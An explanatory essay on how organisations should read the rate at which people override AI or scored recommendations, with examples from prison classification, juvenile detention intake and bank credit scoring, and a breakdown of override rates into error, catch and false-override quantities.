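# How much human disagreement with an AI recommender should an organisation accept?

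## What an override rate measures and what it cannot show

An AI recommender is a model, risk score or AI assistant that proposes a decision to the person who makes it. Banks use recommenders when deciding who gets a loan, courts when deciding who waits for trial at home, and hospitals when deciding which patient a doctor sees first. An override occurs when the person's final decision differs from the recommendation. The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of recommendations the person was free to override. Organisations track overrides partly because they are easy to count from the recommendations and decisions already stored on the computer.

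A customer applies to her bank for a car loan, and the bank's model recommends refusal based on her income, debts and payment history. The loan officer knows that she started a better-paid job last week, so he overrides the model and approves the loan. If the officers at that branch handle 1,000 applications in a year and override the model in 80 of them, the branch's override rate is 8 percent.

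The officer's override was more lenient because it treated the customer more favourably than the model recommended. The Open Risk Manual, an online reference work on risk management, uses the credit trade's terms. In a low-side override the lender accepts a risk that the system would reject, and in a high-side override (a stricter one) the lender rejects a risk that the system would accept. The officer also used discretion. If the bank had a standing rule to refuse anyone with an open bankruptcy case, whatever the score, a refusal under that rule would be a policy override and would provide no information about the officer's judgement. To assess how its officers judge, a bank has to count discretionary and policy overrides separately.

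Suppose the bank sets an override band of 3 to 12 percent and investigates any branch whose rate falls outside it. (One standard in prison classification is 5 to 15 percent.) The upper limit protects the bank's investment in the model. If the model predicts repayment better than officers do, needless overrides lose some of that advantage and treat applicants with identical files differently. The lower limit protects the purpose of having officers, which is to catch the model's mistakes. ThinkTech's *Overreliance on AI*, a guidance page from a non-governmental organisation, suggests that a rate consistently below 5 percent may be a sign of rubber-stamping where some disagreement is expected. It adds that the AI might simply be very accurate. This is a serious problem for any lower limit, because rubber-stamping and an accurate model call for opposite responses.

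### Why people depart from recommendations, and why they follow them

The most defensible reason for an override is private information, meaning facts that the decision-maker has and the model does not, such as the customer's new job. Hospital prescribing systems provide many real examples because they often ask doctors why they dismissed a drug-safety alert. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies of such alerts. Doctors commonly wrote that the patient had tolerated the drug before, and some wrote that the allergy in the patient's record was a mistake.

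Other doctors wrote that the benefit outweighed the risk. This is a different sort of disagreement, because a doctor may work from the same facts as the software but have a different goal or a different limit on acceptable risk. A loan officer who would accept a one-in-ten chance of default to keep a good customer will often override a model whose cut-off is one in twenty, even if both estimates of the chance are correct. Whether the recommendation was wrong then depends on which threshold the bank endorses.

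The officer may also override a recommendation because he misread a payslip or is lenient with applicants who remind him of himself. In the records, these overrides look the same as informed ones. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) asks whether bail judges' discretionary overrides add private information or reintroduce human biases and mistakes. Distrust of machines can also produce overrides, though not reliably. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) reports that researchers have observed both "algorithm aversion", where people use human recommendations more than an AI's, and "algorithm appreciation", where they do the reverse.

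Following a recommendation is just as ambiguous. One officer may study the file, form a view and find that the model agrees, while another clicks "accept" without opening the file, and both leave the same record. Telling them apart requires knowing what each officer thought before seeing the advice. The scoring scheme in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts someone as relying on the AI, or declining to, only when their first judgement conflicted with the advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) also assumes access to the person's prior prediction. Workplaces seldom have it. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2025), Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues point out that many real decisions include no independent human judgement before the AI is consulted, and that asking for one may anchor people to their first guess.

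Most lower limits are meant to guard against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring, uses a definition from earlier research by Mosier and colleagues that distinguishes omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system failed to flag it, from commission errors, in which a person follows a system's wrong instruction. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with what they believed was a new AI product. When its suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced readers. The AI was simulated, and the researchers made it wrong in 12 of the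 last 40 cases, so the figures do not transfer directly to a clinic, but they do show that expertise gives only partial protection.

Better software does not remove the problem and may make it worse. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes that highly accurate automation increases automation bias, so clinicians are less able to spot the remaining failures. An organisation with an excellent model should therefore expect few overrides, both because the model is rarely wrong and because staff are less likely to notice when it is.

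Working conditions also affect the override rate. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists heavy workload, complex tasks and lack of time among the factors that make automation bias more likely, and *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) cites several studies that link harder tasks with stronger over-reliance. Overriding a recommendation often takes more effort than following it, since the person may have to type in a reason or convince a supervisor.

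Fear of blame can also discourage overrides, because a doctor who expects to be held liable for rejecting AI advice has a reason to follow it even when she doubts it. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which an AI recommended standard or unusual care, a physician accepted or rejected the advice, and harm followed. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) summarises the American experimental evidence and reports that lay jurors are more likely to hold a physician liable if the physician rejected an AI recommendation.

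### Four quantities behind the rate

What an organisation wants is appropriate reliance: people follow the recommendation when it is right and depart from it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting incorrect advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance, and notes that agreement with the AI alone is too thin a measure of either. Four quantities make the point precise:

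- e is the recommender's error rate, the share of all recommendations that are wrong.
- s is the share of wrong recommendations that people override.
- f is the share of right recommendations that people override.
- r is the override rate, and it follows from the other three: r = e·s + (1 − e)·f.

The first term, e·s, covers overrides that fix a mistake, and the second, (1 − e)·f, covers those that reject a correct recommendation. Dividing the first term by the override rate, r, gives the override precision, e·s/r, which is the share of overrides in which the recommendation was wrong. A perfect checker has s = 100 percent and f = 0, so their override rate equals the error rate, e. Someone who overrides without regard to whether the recommendation is right has s equal to f.

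Suppose two teams each handle 1,000 cases with the same recommender, which is wrong in 10 percent of them. Each case has only two possible decisions, so an override always corrects a wrong recommendation and always turns a right one into an error. Team A overrides 60 percent of the wrong recommendations and 5 percent of the right ones. Team B overrides the same number of cases as Team A but chooses them at random.

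| | Team A | Team B (on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden, of 100 | 60 | 10.5 |
| Right recommendations overridden, of 900 | 45 | 94.5 |
| Overrides, of 1,000 recommendations | 105 | 105 |
| Override precision | 57% | 10% |
| Errors with no overrides | 100 | 100 |
| Errors after overrides | 85 | 184 |

Both teams have an override rate of 10.5 percent, well within the bank's band. Team A leaves 40 of the original errors standing and adds 45 new ones, for a total of 85, while Team B nearly doubles the errors. Each override either removes one error or adds one, so overrides reduce the total only if precision is above 50 percent. This break-even point moves if some errors cost more than others. Even Team A, which overrides well, needed 105 overrides to remove a net 15 errors.

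A team could also make 105 overrides and do better or worse than either of these two. If the overrides included all 100 wrong recommendations, 5 errors would remain. If all 105 fell on right recommendations, there would be 205. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) gives a starker example. If an AI is right 66.7 percent of the time and people follow it 66.7 percent of the time, the final decisions can be anywhere from 33.3 to 100 percent accurate. An override rate that matches the error rate can therefore result from perfect checking or from checking that only adds errors, though a manager might well take it for a healthy sign.

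Experiments in which the researchers know the right answers show where real people fall in that range. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable, with AI advice that was right in exactly 75 percent of cases. Participants overrode 30.5 percent of the recommendations, not far from the AI's error rate of 25 percent. But 20.8 points of that were overrides of correct advice and only 9.7 of wrong advice. In the terms above, s was about 39 percent, f about 28 percent and precision about 32 percent. Overriding raised errors from 25 to about 36 percent of decisions. The participants were not professional appraisers, who might well have done better.

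The same experiment shows how a change in the override rate can mislead. Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict, while others also saw its separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications, with explanations. The fuller display lowered the override rate from 35.1 to 25.9 percent and raised accuracy from 61.8 to 66.9 percent. Accuracy rose because participants agreed more often with an AI that was usually right, but the share of its wrong recommendations that they caught fell from 43.8 to 35.4 percent.

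Even a high override rate can be too low when the AI is often wrong. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 physicians, more than a third of them final-year students, classify heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI that became less accurate during the session. In the first ten cases the AI was right 90 percent of the time and the physicians scored 81 percent, so they must have overridden more correct recommendations than wrong ones. In the last ten cases the AI was always wrong and the physicians scored 58 percent. Because there were only two possible answers, every correct answer in those cases was an override. An override rate of 58 percent would exceed almost any upper limit, but the right rate for those cases was 100 percent. Only 12.5 percent of the participants reported,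 without prompting, that they had noticed the decline. Half of the participants had to commit to their own answer before they saw the AI's, but this did not help overall.

### Which recommendations, and in which direction

An override rate means little without knowledge of the recommender behind it, as drug alerts show. In one study that Poly and colleagues tabulate, doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney-function alerts at nearly the same rate, 77.4 and 78.0 percent. Reviewers who compared the cases with published guidance judged 92 percent of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12 percent of the kidney overrides.

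Sometimes a high override rate mainly reflects poor software. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* examined 382 alerts for 20 drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode, and found only 28 of them, or 7.3 percent, clinically relevant. The researchers picked those drugs because they suspected the alerts were poor, so the figure does not describe the whole system. Still, capping overrides of alerts like these would push doctors to follow clinically irrelevant advice.

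The override rate also depends on the denominator. That hospital's system produced 39,286 alerts on 374,133 medication orders. If doctors had overridden 80 percent of the alerts (a made-up figure), the override rate would be 8.4 percent when measured against all orders. Anyone comparing two organisations' rates has to check that both use the same denominator.

A single rate also counts stricter and more lenient overrides together, although people may be much better at one than at the other. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8 and others saw work that deserved 2, and they all had a list showing which answers were correct. When the proposed mark was too harsh, the marks given by teachers who believed it came from an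 AI were 22 percent further from the fair mark than those given by teachers who believed it came from a colleague. When the proposed mark was too generous, believing it came from an AI made no detectable difference. A school that tracked only how often teachers changed the AI's marks could miss that its students were losing points.

### Selective labels

This suggests that organisations should measure e, s and f instead of r, but they often cannot see which recommendations were wrong. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty, which arises because earlier human decisions determine which outcomes are recorded. A bank learns whether a customer repays only if it lends to her. If an officer approves a loan against the model's advice, the bank eventually finds out whether the officer was right, but if an officer refuses a customer whom the model recommended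 approving, it never does. Similarly, a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases him, so it cannot check a decision to detain someone with a low risk score. The court cannot fill this gap with data on the defendants it did release, because judges chose them for reasons that may not appear in the data. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) found the same problem in research on medical testing, child welfare and hiring. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, notes that, in general, the data for judging a new system come from the decision process that the system is meant to improve.

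Reviewing a sample of files partly solves this problem. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends combining correction rates with qualitative case reviews, because a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight. The sample has to include followed recommendations as well as overridden ones. Suppose reviewers of Team A's files find that the recommendation was wrong in 57 percent of the overridden cases and 4.5 percent of the followed ones. The recommender's error rate is then 0.57 × 10.5 percent plus 0.045 × 89.5 percent, or about 10 percent, and s and f can be calculated from it. Reviewing only the overrides would give the precision but would not reveal the errors that officers missed. The work is slow, since a hundred followed files would contain only four or five mistakes, and reviewers who can see the officer's decision may defer to it.

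## Prison classification: a standard of 5 to 15 percent

When someone enters an American prison, officials assign them a custody level, usually minimum, medium, close or maximum. The level determines which prison they go to and how closely staff supervise them. Until the 1970s officials relied on their own judgement. Several courts ruled that prison systems had to show their classifications were not arbitrary. Prison populations were also growing fast, riots had broken out in some of the largest prisons, and governments wanted better forecasts of how many high-security beds they would need. California and the Federal Bureau of Prisons built the first scored classification systems. James Austin wrote in a 2003 brief for the National Institute of Corrections, an agency of the US Department of Justice, that no other prison system used one before 1980. Virtually all 50 states have adopted one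 since.

New Mexico's form for new arrivals resembles most others. A classification officer scores eight factors, including past violence in custody, escape history, age and gang membership. The severity of the current conviction is worth 1 to 7 points. The total, which can be from −1 to 32, places the person in one of four levels, from Level I (the least restrictive) to Level IV. *New Mexico Corrections Department (NMCD) External Classification Validation Study* (Severson, Guerin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the form's designers chose the cut-offs by professional judgement and expert consultation, and that nobody had validated the form since its introduction in 2003. At later reviews, a second form gives more weight to conduct in custody, so people who behave well can move to a lower level.

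The scored level is a recommendation, and staff can override it.

### The standard and its basis

Under the standard in *Objective Prison Classification* (Hardyman and Austin, 2021), a guide the institute published for prison agencies, discretionary overrides should determine 5 to 15 percent of a prison population's custody levels. About half of those overrides should be more lenient than the score and half stricter. An officer might choose a lower level for someone who behaved exceptionally well during an earlier sentence, or a higher one because of the nature of the current offence. Policy overrides, which the guide calls non-discretionary, do not count towards the range. An example would be an agency rule barring from minimum security anyone with more than two years left to serve.

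The guide does not say what specific problem a rate of 4 or 16 percent indicates. It warns that staff who rarely override may not be using their professional judgement, which would leave some people at the wrong level. It also warns that poorly used overrides make decisions inconsistent, and it lists high override rates among the problems that have led agencies to rework their systems. In Wisconsin, for example, staff routinely overrode the scores at reclassification, and experienced staff had little faith in the levels the form produced. The guide leaves each agency to decide who reviews overrides. In New Mexico, the central classification bureau must approve discretionary overrides, while supervisors approve mandatory ones.

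Hardyman and Austin call the range "the general standard" but cite no study for it there. Austin's 2003 brief gives the same range, also without a source. According to a disclaimer in the guide, the opinions in it are not necessarily Justice Department policy, so the range is non-binding advice from two experienced consultants. It may well reflect what they saw in agencies they considered well run. If so, it would describe common practice, which is useful for spotting an unusual prison but does not show that prisons inside the range make better decisions.

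A prison would find it hard to derive the range from its form's error rate, because it is hard to say when a custody level is wrong. A perfect checker's override rate equals the error rate, so a band of 5 to 15 percent would suit a form that was wrong in 5 to 15 percent of cases. Hardyman and Austin report an average of 8.4 predatory offences, such as assault or possession of a weapon, per 100 imprisoned men per year. They also estimate that 17.5 percent of men are in close or maximum custody. Even if a different man committed each offence and all of them were in those two levels, more than half of the men there would go a year without one. Strict custody may have prevented some offences, and nobody can tell in advance which men would behave without it.

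Some overrides may simply correct a badly completed form. Under the guide's test of reliability, a form passes if a second staff member who rescores a sample of files reaches the same custody level in at least 90 percent of them, so up to one person in ten could get a different level from a different scorer.

The half-and-half rule has a weakness because staff cannot move anyone below the lowest level or above the highest. Hardyman and Austin estimate that 53.4 percent of imprisoned women are in minimum or community custody and only 9.9 percent in close or maximum, so a careful reviewer has many more chances to raise a woman's level than to lower it. To make equal numbers of overrides in each direction, staff would have to lower levels at a higher rate among the women who could be moved down than they raise them among the women who could be moved up. A particular prison may have a good reason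 to do that, but even-handedness does not require it.

Women's prisons also show how an upper limit on overrides can leave a form's errors uncorrected. In 2001, 86 percent of state agencies used the same criteria for both sexes, although the forms were designed around men and tended to place women in custody that was too strict. Many agencies corrected for this with overrides. Hardyman and Austin accept the practice as a stopgap but prefer separate scoring for women, which would rest on tested factors rather than judgement. Until it had a new form, an agency that enforced a limit of 15 percent, with half of the overrides upward, could have left many women at a level that their behaviour did not justify.

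The standard also does not test whether staff override the right cases. An officer could satisfy both parts of it by choosing one file in ten at random, as Team B did in the previous section, and moving half of those people up and half down.

### Rates in New Mexico, Nebraska and Kansas

New Mexico's prisons fall just inside the standard if only discretionary overrides are counted, and far outside it if overrides required by agency rules are included. Severson (2024), in *Snapshot Analysis of The New Mexico Corrections Department’s Prison Population*, examined the latest classification of everyone in the state's prisons in February 2024. Of 688 people with an initial classification, 520 were at a level other than the one they had scored. Agency rules had moved 480 of them to a higher level, which leaves 40 discretionary overrides, or 5.8 percent of the 688. Yet 65 percent of the new arrivals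 had scored for Level I, and only 4 percent were at that level.

Whether staff override too often depends on which cases are counted. The prison standard counts all 688, and by that measure staff seem to use little discretion. But if they had no say in the 480 cases that a rule decided, they could override only the other 208 recommendations. Their 40 overrides are 19 percent of those, which is above the standard's upper limit of 15 percent.

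Juvenile detention offers a useful comparison, although the standard was written for prisons. When police bring in a young person, an intake officer completes a risk form and decides whether to hold them until their court hearing. Moore and Hobbs (2015), in *Analysis of the Nebraska Intake Risk Assessment Instrument*, studied 1,812 such decisions from September 2013 to August 2014. The form recommended release for a score of 5 or less, release with a restriction such as electronic monitoring for 6 to 9, "staff secure" detention for 10 or 11, and secure detention for 12 or more. Officers overrode 45 percent of the recommendations. They followed 93.5 percent of the recommendations for secure detention but held nearly half of the young people who scored for release.

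Nebraska required a supervisor's approval for every override, and the override rate still reached 45 percent. An approval rule evidently does little to limit overrides if supervisors share the officers' view of the form. Rates across the state's probation districts ranged from 23 to 59 percent. Moore and Hobbs urged the state to set a standard goal for override rates and hold its districts to it.

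The rate was much lower in Sedgwick County, Kansas. The Juvenile Intake & Assessment Center's *2021 KDAI Override Report* lists 70 overrides in 830 assessments with the Kansas Detention Assessment Instrument, the state's risk form. That is 8 percent, or 11 percent excluding the 207 cases where detention was mandatory.

| | Recommendations | All overrides | Discretionary overrides, share of all recommendations | Discretionary overrides, share of cases that no rule decided | Stricter overrides, share of all overrides |
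|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico prisons, initial classification | 688 | 76% | 5.8% | 19% | at least 92% |
| New Mexico prisons, reclassification | 3,399 | 58% | 2.1% | 4.8% | at least 96% |
| Nebraska juvenile detention | 1,812 | 45% | not separated | not separated | 93% |
| Sedgwick County juvenile detention | 830 | 8% | 8% | 11% | 100% |

The New Mexico percentages for discretionary overrides come from subtracting mandatory overrides from the total. Nebraska's 93 percent covers every override that made the outcome stricter, including those for 88 young people whom officers released with a restriction the form had not recommended. Moore and Hobbs give 97 percent, which matches the figure for overrides among detained young people alone.

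Overrides were overwhelmingly stricter in all three places. Officials may fear being blamed for a serious crime by someone they released more than they fear the less visible harm of holding someone unnecessarily. Hardyman and Austin describe a similar pressure on the design of the forms. Agencies keep scoring factors such as sentence length and escape history, which predict little about behaviour in prison, because the public reaction to a single escape or murder would be unbearable.

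Sedgwick County's rate falls inside the 5 to 15 percent range, but 60 of its 70 overrides involved a firearm. If intake staff and judges hold nearly every young person who arrives with a gun, they are following an unwritten policy, and the override rate mostly depends on how many guns the police find. The acceptable rate also did not mean that the form worked. The Crime and Justice Institute's *Kansas Detention Assessment Instrument Validation Report* (2024) used statewide data from 2017 to 2023 and found that the form did not predict new offending among young people released before their hearing. Only one of the form's five parts, the record of earlier cases, was predictive. The data lacked total scores and final placement decisions, so a better dataset might give a more favourable result. Even so, a county could have kept its override rate near 10 percent for years while following recommendations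 of little value.

### How overrides spoiled the test of Nebraska's form

Moore and Hobbs wanted to know whether the Nebraska form predicted new offences and missed court dates. They could observe these outcomes only for the 621 young people whom officers released, not for the 1,191 whom officers detained. Frequent overrides worsened this problem, known as selective labels, by removing hundreds of low scorers from the sample. Of those released, 52 (8.4 percent) faced a new charge before their hearing, and 38 of the 569 with a known court date (6.7 percent) failed to appear.

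Suppose, as a made-up example, that 100 young people score for release and 20 of them would reoffend if released. Officers with good private information detain 45 of the 100, including 15 of the 20. Of the 55 they release, 5 reoffend, a rate of 9 percent. The officers' choices lowered the rate from 20 percent in the group the form selected, but an evaluator credits the form with finding safe young people. If the officers had picked the 45 at random, about 11 of the 55 would have reoffended, and the observed rate would have stayed at 20 percent.

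Nebraska's low rate of new charges therefore has at least two explanations. The form may have identified low-risk young people correctly, in which case officers detained hundreds of them unnecessarily. Or the form may have been mediocre and the officers good at identifying who would reoffend. If the officers' choices were unrelated to risk, the 578 young people they detained despite a score for release would have reoffended at about the same rate as those they let go, so about 49 would have faced a new charge and 529 would not.

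The comparison between high and low scores was also weak. Officers released only 18 young people who had scored for detention. Released young people who went on to face a new charge had an average score of 5.37, compared with 4.94 for everyone released. The gap may be small because the form does not separate high-risk from low-risk people well, or because officers had already detained the riskiest. Moore and Hobbs concluded that the form appeared to be valid but urged caution because of the override rate.

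Severson and colleagues had the same problem in New Mexico. To test the forms, they needed people who were housed at the level their scores indicated, so they had to discard 52 percent of initial classification records and 42 percent of reclassification records because of overrides. The remaining people were unusual in at least one way, because no rule or official had moved them to a different level.

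An organisation that overrides half of its recommendations struggles to find out how good they are, which is a reason to set an upper limit on overrides whether or not staff judge well. But a low override rate would not have solved Nebraska's problem, because if officers had followed every recommendation, nobody would have learned how the young people who scored for detention would have behaved at home.

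### Limiting the size of an adjustment

*Juvenile Detention Risk Assessment* (Steinhart, 2006) is a guide written for the Annie E. Casey Foundation, a charity that has funded detention reform in many American counties. It lists excessive override rates among the common problems with new risk forms. It also covers aggravating and mitigating factors, which raise or lower the basic score so that an officer can account for individual circumstances without discarding the recommendation.

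Nebraska's form had such a device, which could add or subtract 1 to 3 points for factors such as school, employment and substance abuse. Three points matter a great deal near a threshold. Raising a young person's score from 9 to 12 changes the recommendation from release with a restriction to secure detention, whereas raising it from 5 to 8 still leaves it too low for detention.

But Nebraska also allowed full overrides, and officers used them to detain 251 young people who had scored 5 or less, at least five points short of any form of detention. A rule that limited every departure to three points would have prevented all 251 detentions, while still allowing officers to detain people who had scored 7, 8 or 9.

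This kind of cap limits how far an officer can depart from the score, whereas an override band limits how often. The cap suits an organisation that trusts its form to separate extreme cases but not to rank those near a cutoff. It makes officers' departures harder to monitor, because the points they add become part of the score. An officer who adds three points to every borderline case may never appear in the override count, so the organisation has to record the score before and after any adjustment.

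### Whether overrides improved prediction

A direct test compares how well the original risk level and the staff-adjusted level predict reoffending for the same people. If staff add useful private information, the adjusted level should predict better. McCafferty (2017), in *Professional Discretion and the Predictive Validity of a Juvenile Risk Assessment Instrument*, made this comparison with a statewide sample of young people in Ohio. Both levels predicted reoffending, but the overrides, taken together, weakened the prediction.

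Some of the overrides could still have been well founded but outnumbered by poor ones, as happened with the used-car buyers in the previous section. The comparison also has a bias that is hard to remove. Staff may supervise a young person more closely after moving them to a higher risk level, and if that prevents offending, the override will look like an error. Conversely, McCafferty cites research in which intensive treatment made low-risk young people more likely to offend, and in such cases a mistaken upward override would look correct.

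The New Mexico figures are ambiguous in the same way. People who scored for Level II and stayed there averaged 2.41 incidents of misconduct, and people who scored for Level III and stayed there averaged 2.87. Those who scored for Level II but went to Level III averaged only 1.10. Severson and colleagues read this as a sign that the people moved up had never belonged with the higher-risk group. That is plausible, because most were moved under rules about things like medical needs or pending charges elsewhere. But a stricter prison limits movement and contact with others, which may itself reduce misconduct, as the researchers acknowledge in their review of earlier studies.

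People who scored for Level III but were moved down to Level II averaged 1.48 incidents, about half the figure for those who stayed in Level III. A looser regime gives people more opportunity to break rules, so the setting is a less likely explanation here. New Mexico's mandatory overrides can only raise a custody level, so these moves were discretionary. Staff may have picked out people whose scores overstated their risk.

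### Goals that the score leaves out

Supporters of overrides can argue that predictive accuracy is the wrong way to judge them. Nebraska law allowed detention when it was urgently necessary to protect the young person, as well as to protect others or prevent flight from the court's jurisdiction. The state's form lowered the score if a guardian could collect and supervise the young person, but such factors changed the score by at most 3 points, so a 14-year-old with no adult to go home to could still score low enough for release. About 12 percent of the overrides into detention were made because no parent or other responsible adult was willing to take the young person home. An officer who overrides for this reason may agree with the form that the risk of reoffending is low.

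Steinhart's guide divides the work in this way by design. The forms it recommends measure the risk of a new offence or a missed court date. They deliberately leave out danger to self, because an intake worker has to judge from direct observation whether someone is suicidal, intoxicated or in need of treatment. A worker who detains a suicidal teenager with a low score is using the override as the designers intended.

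In New Mexico, staff told Severson and colleagues that classification served several purposes, including safety, preventing reoffending after release, and placing people in prisons that could care for them. Mental health and medical restrictions were the most common reason for mandatory overrides of people who had scored for Level I, since some lower-security prisons lacked the services these people needed. One officer described a man who could not go to a lower level because he was on insulin, and thought it wrong to hold that against him.

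The objection is sound, but it justifies fewer overrides than it might seem to. Officers gave the reason "other" for two-thirds of Nebraska's overrides into detention, and their notes show that they most often meant the young person might run away. The form already counted earlier runaway behaviour, but officers gave it far more weight. Of the young people they released with a known court date, 93 percent turned up. Steinhart adds that officials have long abused protection as a ground for detention and have locked up healthy children with attentive families "for their own good". He argues that if a child needs care but the score does not justify detention, the authorities should provide that care somewhere less restrictive.

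Severson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about adults. They advise New Mexico to stop raising custody levels for medical reasons and instead bring health services to the lower-security prisons or transfer people between prisons of the same level. Until an agency can do that, it can at least record the goal of each override. A reviewer can then check whether a man moved for his diabetes received treatment, which his later disciplinary record would not show.

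## Bank credit: caps on overrides and trials of loan officers' discretion

A lender eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, whereas nobody can say for certain that a prison put someone at the wrong custody level. Credit is therefore one of the better places to study whether overrides help, at least for the loans that a lender makes. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, also issued written guidance on counting overrides in May 1997 and withdrew it in April 2026.

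### The 1997 guidance

A credit scoring model gives each applicant points for facts such as past late payments, and the bank sets a cut-off score for approval. By 1997 banks were scoring applications for credit cards, mortgages, instalment loans and small business loans. *Credit Scoring Models* (OCC Bulletin 97-24, 1997) describes problems that OCC examiners had found in how some banks used the models, including "excessive overrides".

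The bulletin's appendix sorts overrides by reason into policy overrides and two discretionary kinds, informational and intuitive. An informational override rests on something the model lacks, such as the applicant's large deposits at the bank. An intuitive override rests on "gut feeling". Separating the two is useful because a reviewer can check whether the deposits exist, but can do little with a gut feeling except wait to see whether the borrower repays. If officers keep citing deposits, the bank can also add them to the model.

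The OCC told each bank to write its own policy on maximum override rates rather than setting one limit for all, and noted that the manual for a purchased model gives a reasonable level. Whether a rate was excessive depended on the type of loan, whether the model advised people or drove an automated system, and how recently the bank had moved from human judgement to scoring. A bank making that change might exceed its normal limit until its staff had some confidence in the scores. The agency also wanted a report on all overrides by reason, and wanted banks to phase out any they could not show to be effective.

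Unlike the prison standard, the bulletin sets no lower limit on overrides, so a bank could decide on the score alone if it tested the model regularly. Analysts who study thousands of loans at once would then be responsible for catching mistakes, instead of the officers who read each file. Analysts are better placed to notice that the model has underestimated risk since the economy turned, but only an officer will hear that a particular customer started a better-paid job last week.

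### Two rates and a grey area

The OCC recommended a separate override rate for each direction. The high-side rate is the number of applicants the bank declined despite a score above the cut-off, divided by all applicants who scored above it. The low-side rate is the number it approved despite a score below the cut-off, divided by all who scored below it. Each denominator contains only the recommendations that an officer could have overridden in that direction. The OCC defined these formulas because companies that sold scoring models calculated the rates in different ways.

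Some banks approved applicants with high scores, declined those with low scores and sent everyone in between to an analyst. In the OCC's example, the middle range was 190 to 210. Suppose a bank with this arrangement receives 10,000 applications in a year.

| Score | Applicants | Approved | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210 or more | 6,000 | 5,700 | 300 |
| 190 to 209 | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| Below 190 | 3,000 | 90 | 2,910 |

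Banks commonly left the middle range out when they counted overrides. This bank would then have a high-side rate of 5 percent (300 of 6,000) and a low-side rate of 3 percent (90 of 3,000). The OCC called the practice inappropriate and recommended using the upper score, 210, as the cut-off when measuring overrides. With that cut-off, the high-side rate stays at 5 percent, but the low-side rate rises to about 17 percent (690 of 4,000).

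The banks argued, reasonably, that an analyst who approves someone between 190 and 209 has not overridden the model, because it makes no recommendation in that range. But if these approvals don't count as overrides, a bank could lower its override rate by widening the range, without changing any decisions. A bank also needs evidence most about the applicants in this range, because a small change in the cut-off would change their result. The OCC wanted banks to study these decisions to see how well the model assessed marginal applicants. Reporting the three ranges separately, as the table does, gives a manager both figures and removes the incentive to widen the range.

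The choice of denominator matters almost as much. The same 690 approvals are 17 percent of the applicants who scored below 210, 11 percent of the loans the bank approved and 7 percent of all applications. The bank would exceed a 10 percent cap on either of the first two measures, but not on the third.

### The unwritten 10 percent rule

Many lenders believed that the OCC had a threshold for overrides. In December 1999 a reader asked a trade publication whether examiners looked for discrimination once a lender overrode more than 10 percent of its scores. Compliance Action (1999) replied that this was "the word on the street", at least about the OCC, but that the examination procedures contained no such rule and lenders should not rely on it. The figure was therefore a rumour, though a lender that believed it may well have treated it as a regulation.

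The publication itself argued that a lender with more than 10 percent overrides in either direction was not really following its scoring system, and that an audit should start at 5 percent or even less. It advised auditors to look for patterns by branch and by officer, especially a single officer who "believes that he or she knows better than the system". This is sensible because an average can hide such an officer. If 19 officers override 3 percent of their recommendations and one officer with the same caseload overrides 60 percent, the overall rate is still below 6 percent.

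A 5 percent override rate would trigger an audit at a bank that followed this advice, but it would be at the bottom of a prison's accepted range. No evidence suggests that credit scores are wrong less often than custody scores by an amount that would justify the difference. Bankers mainly worried about staff who ignored a good model. Prison officials shared that worry but also wanted proof that staff were using their judgement.

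### Why overrides attract fair-lending scrutiny

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex, religion, national origin and age. The Fair Housing Act adds disability and family status for home loans. Both laws forbid disparate treatment, which means treating similar applicants differently on one of these grounds. The OCC reasoned that if a bank decides by score alone, applicants with different scores are not similar in creditworthiness, so giving them different results is not disparate treatment. Once officers can override the score, the bank has to explain why it made an exception for one applicant and not for another.

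The agency told its examiners to focus particularly on overrides. They might start with comparison-group applicants whom officers had approved despite low scores, and look for applicants from a protected group who had similar scores but were declined. Or they might start with protected-group applicants whom officers had declined despite high scores, and compare them with similar applicants who were approved. In both cases the examiners would then read the files to see whether the declined applicants were as well qualified as the approved ones.

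Suppose the invented bank makes mortgages, and the 1,000 applicants in its middle range include 500 who are white and 500 who are Black. Its analysts approve 350 of the white applicants (70 percent) and 250 of the Black applicants (50 percent). The low-side rate is 17 percent, the same as if they had approved 300 from each group, so an override cap would not reveal the difference. A lower cap would reduce the number of exceptions, but the bank could still give all of them to one group.

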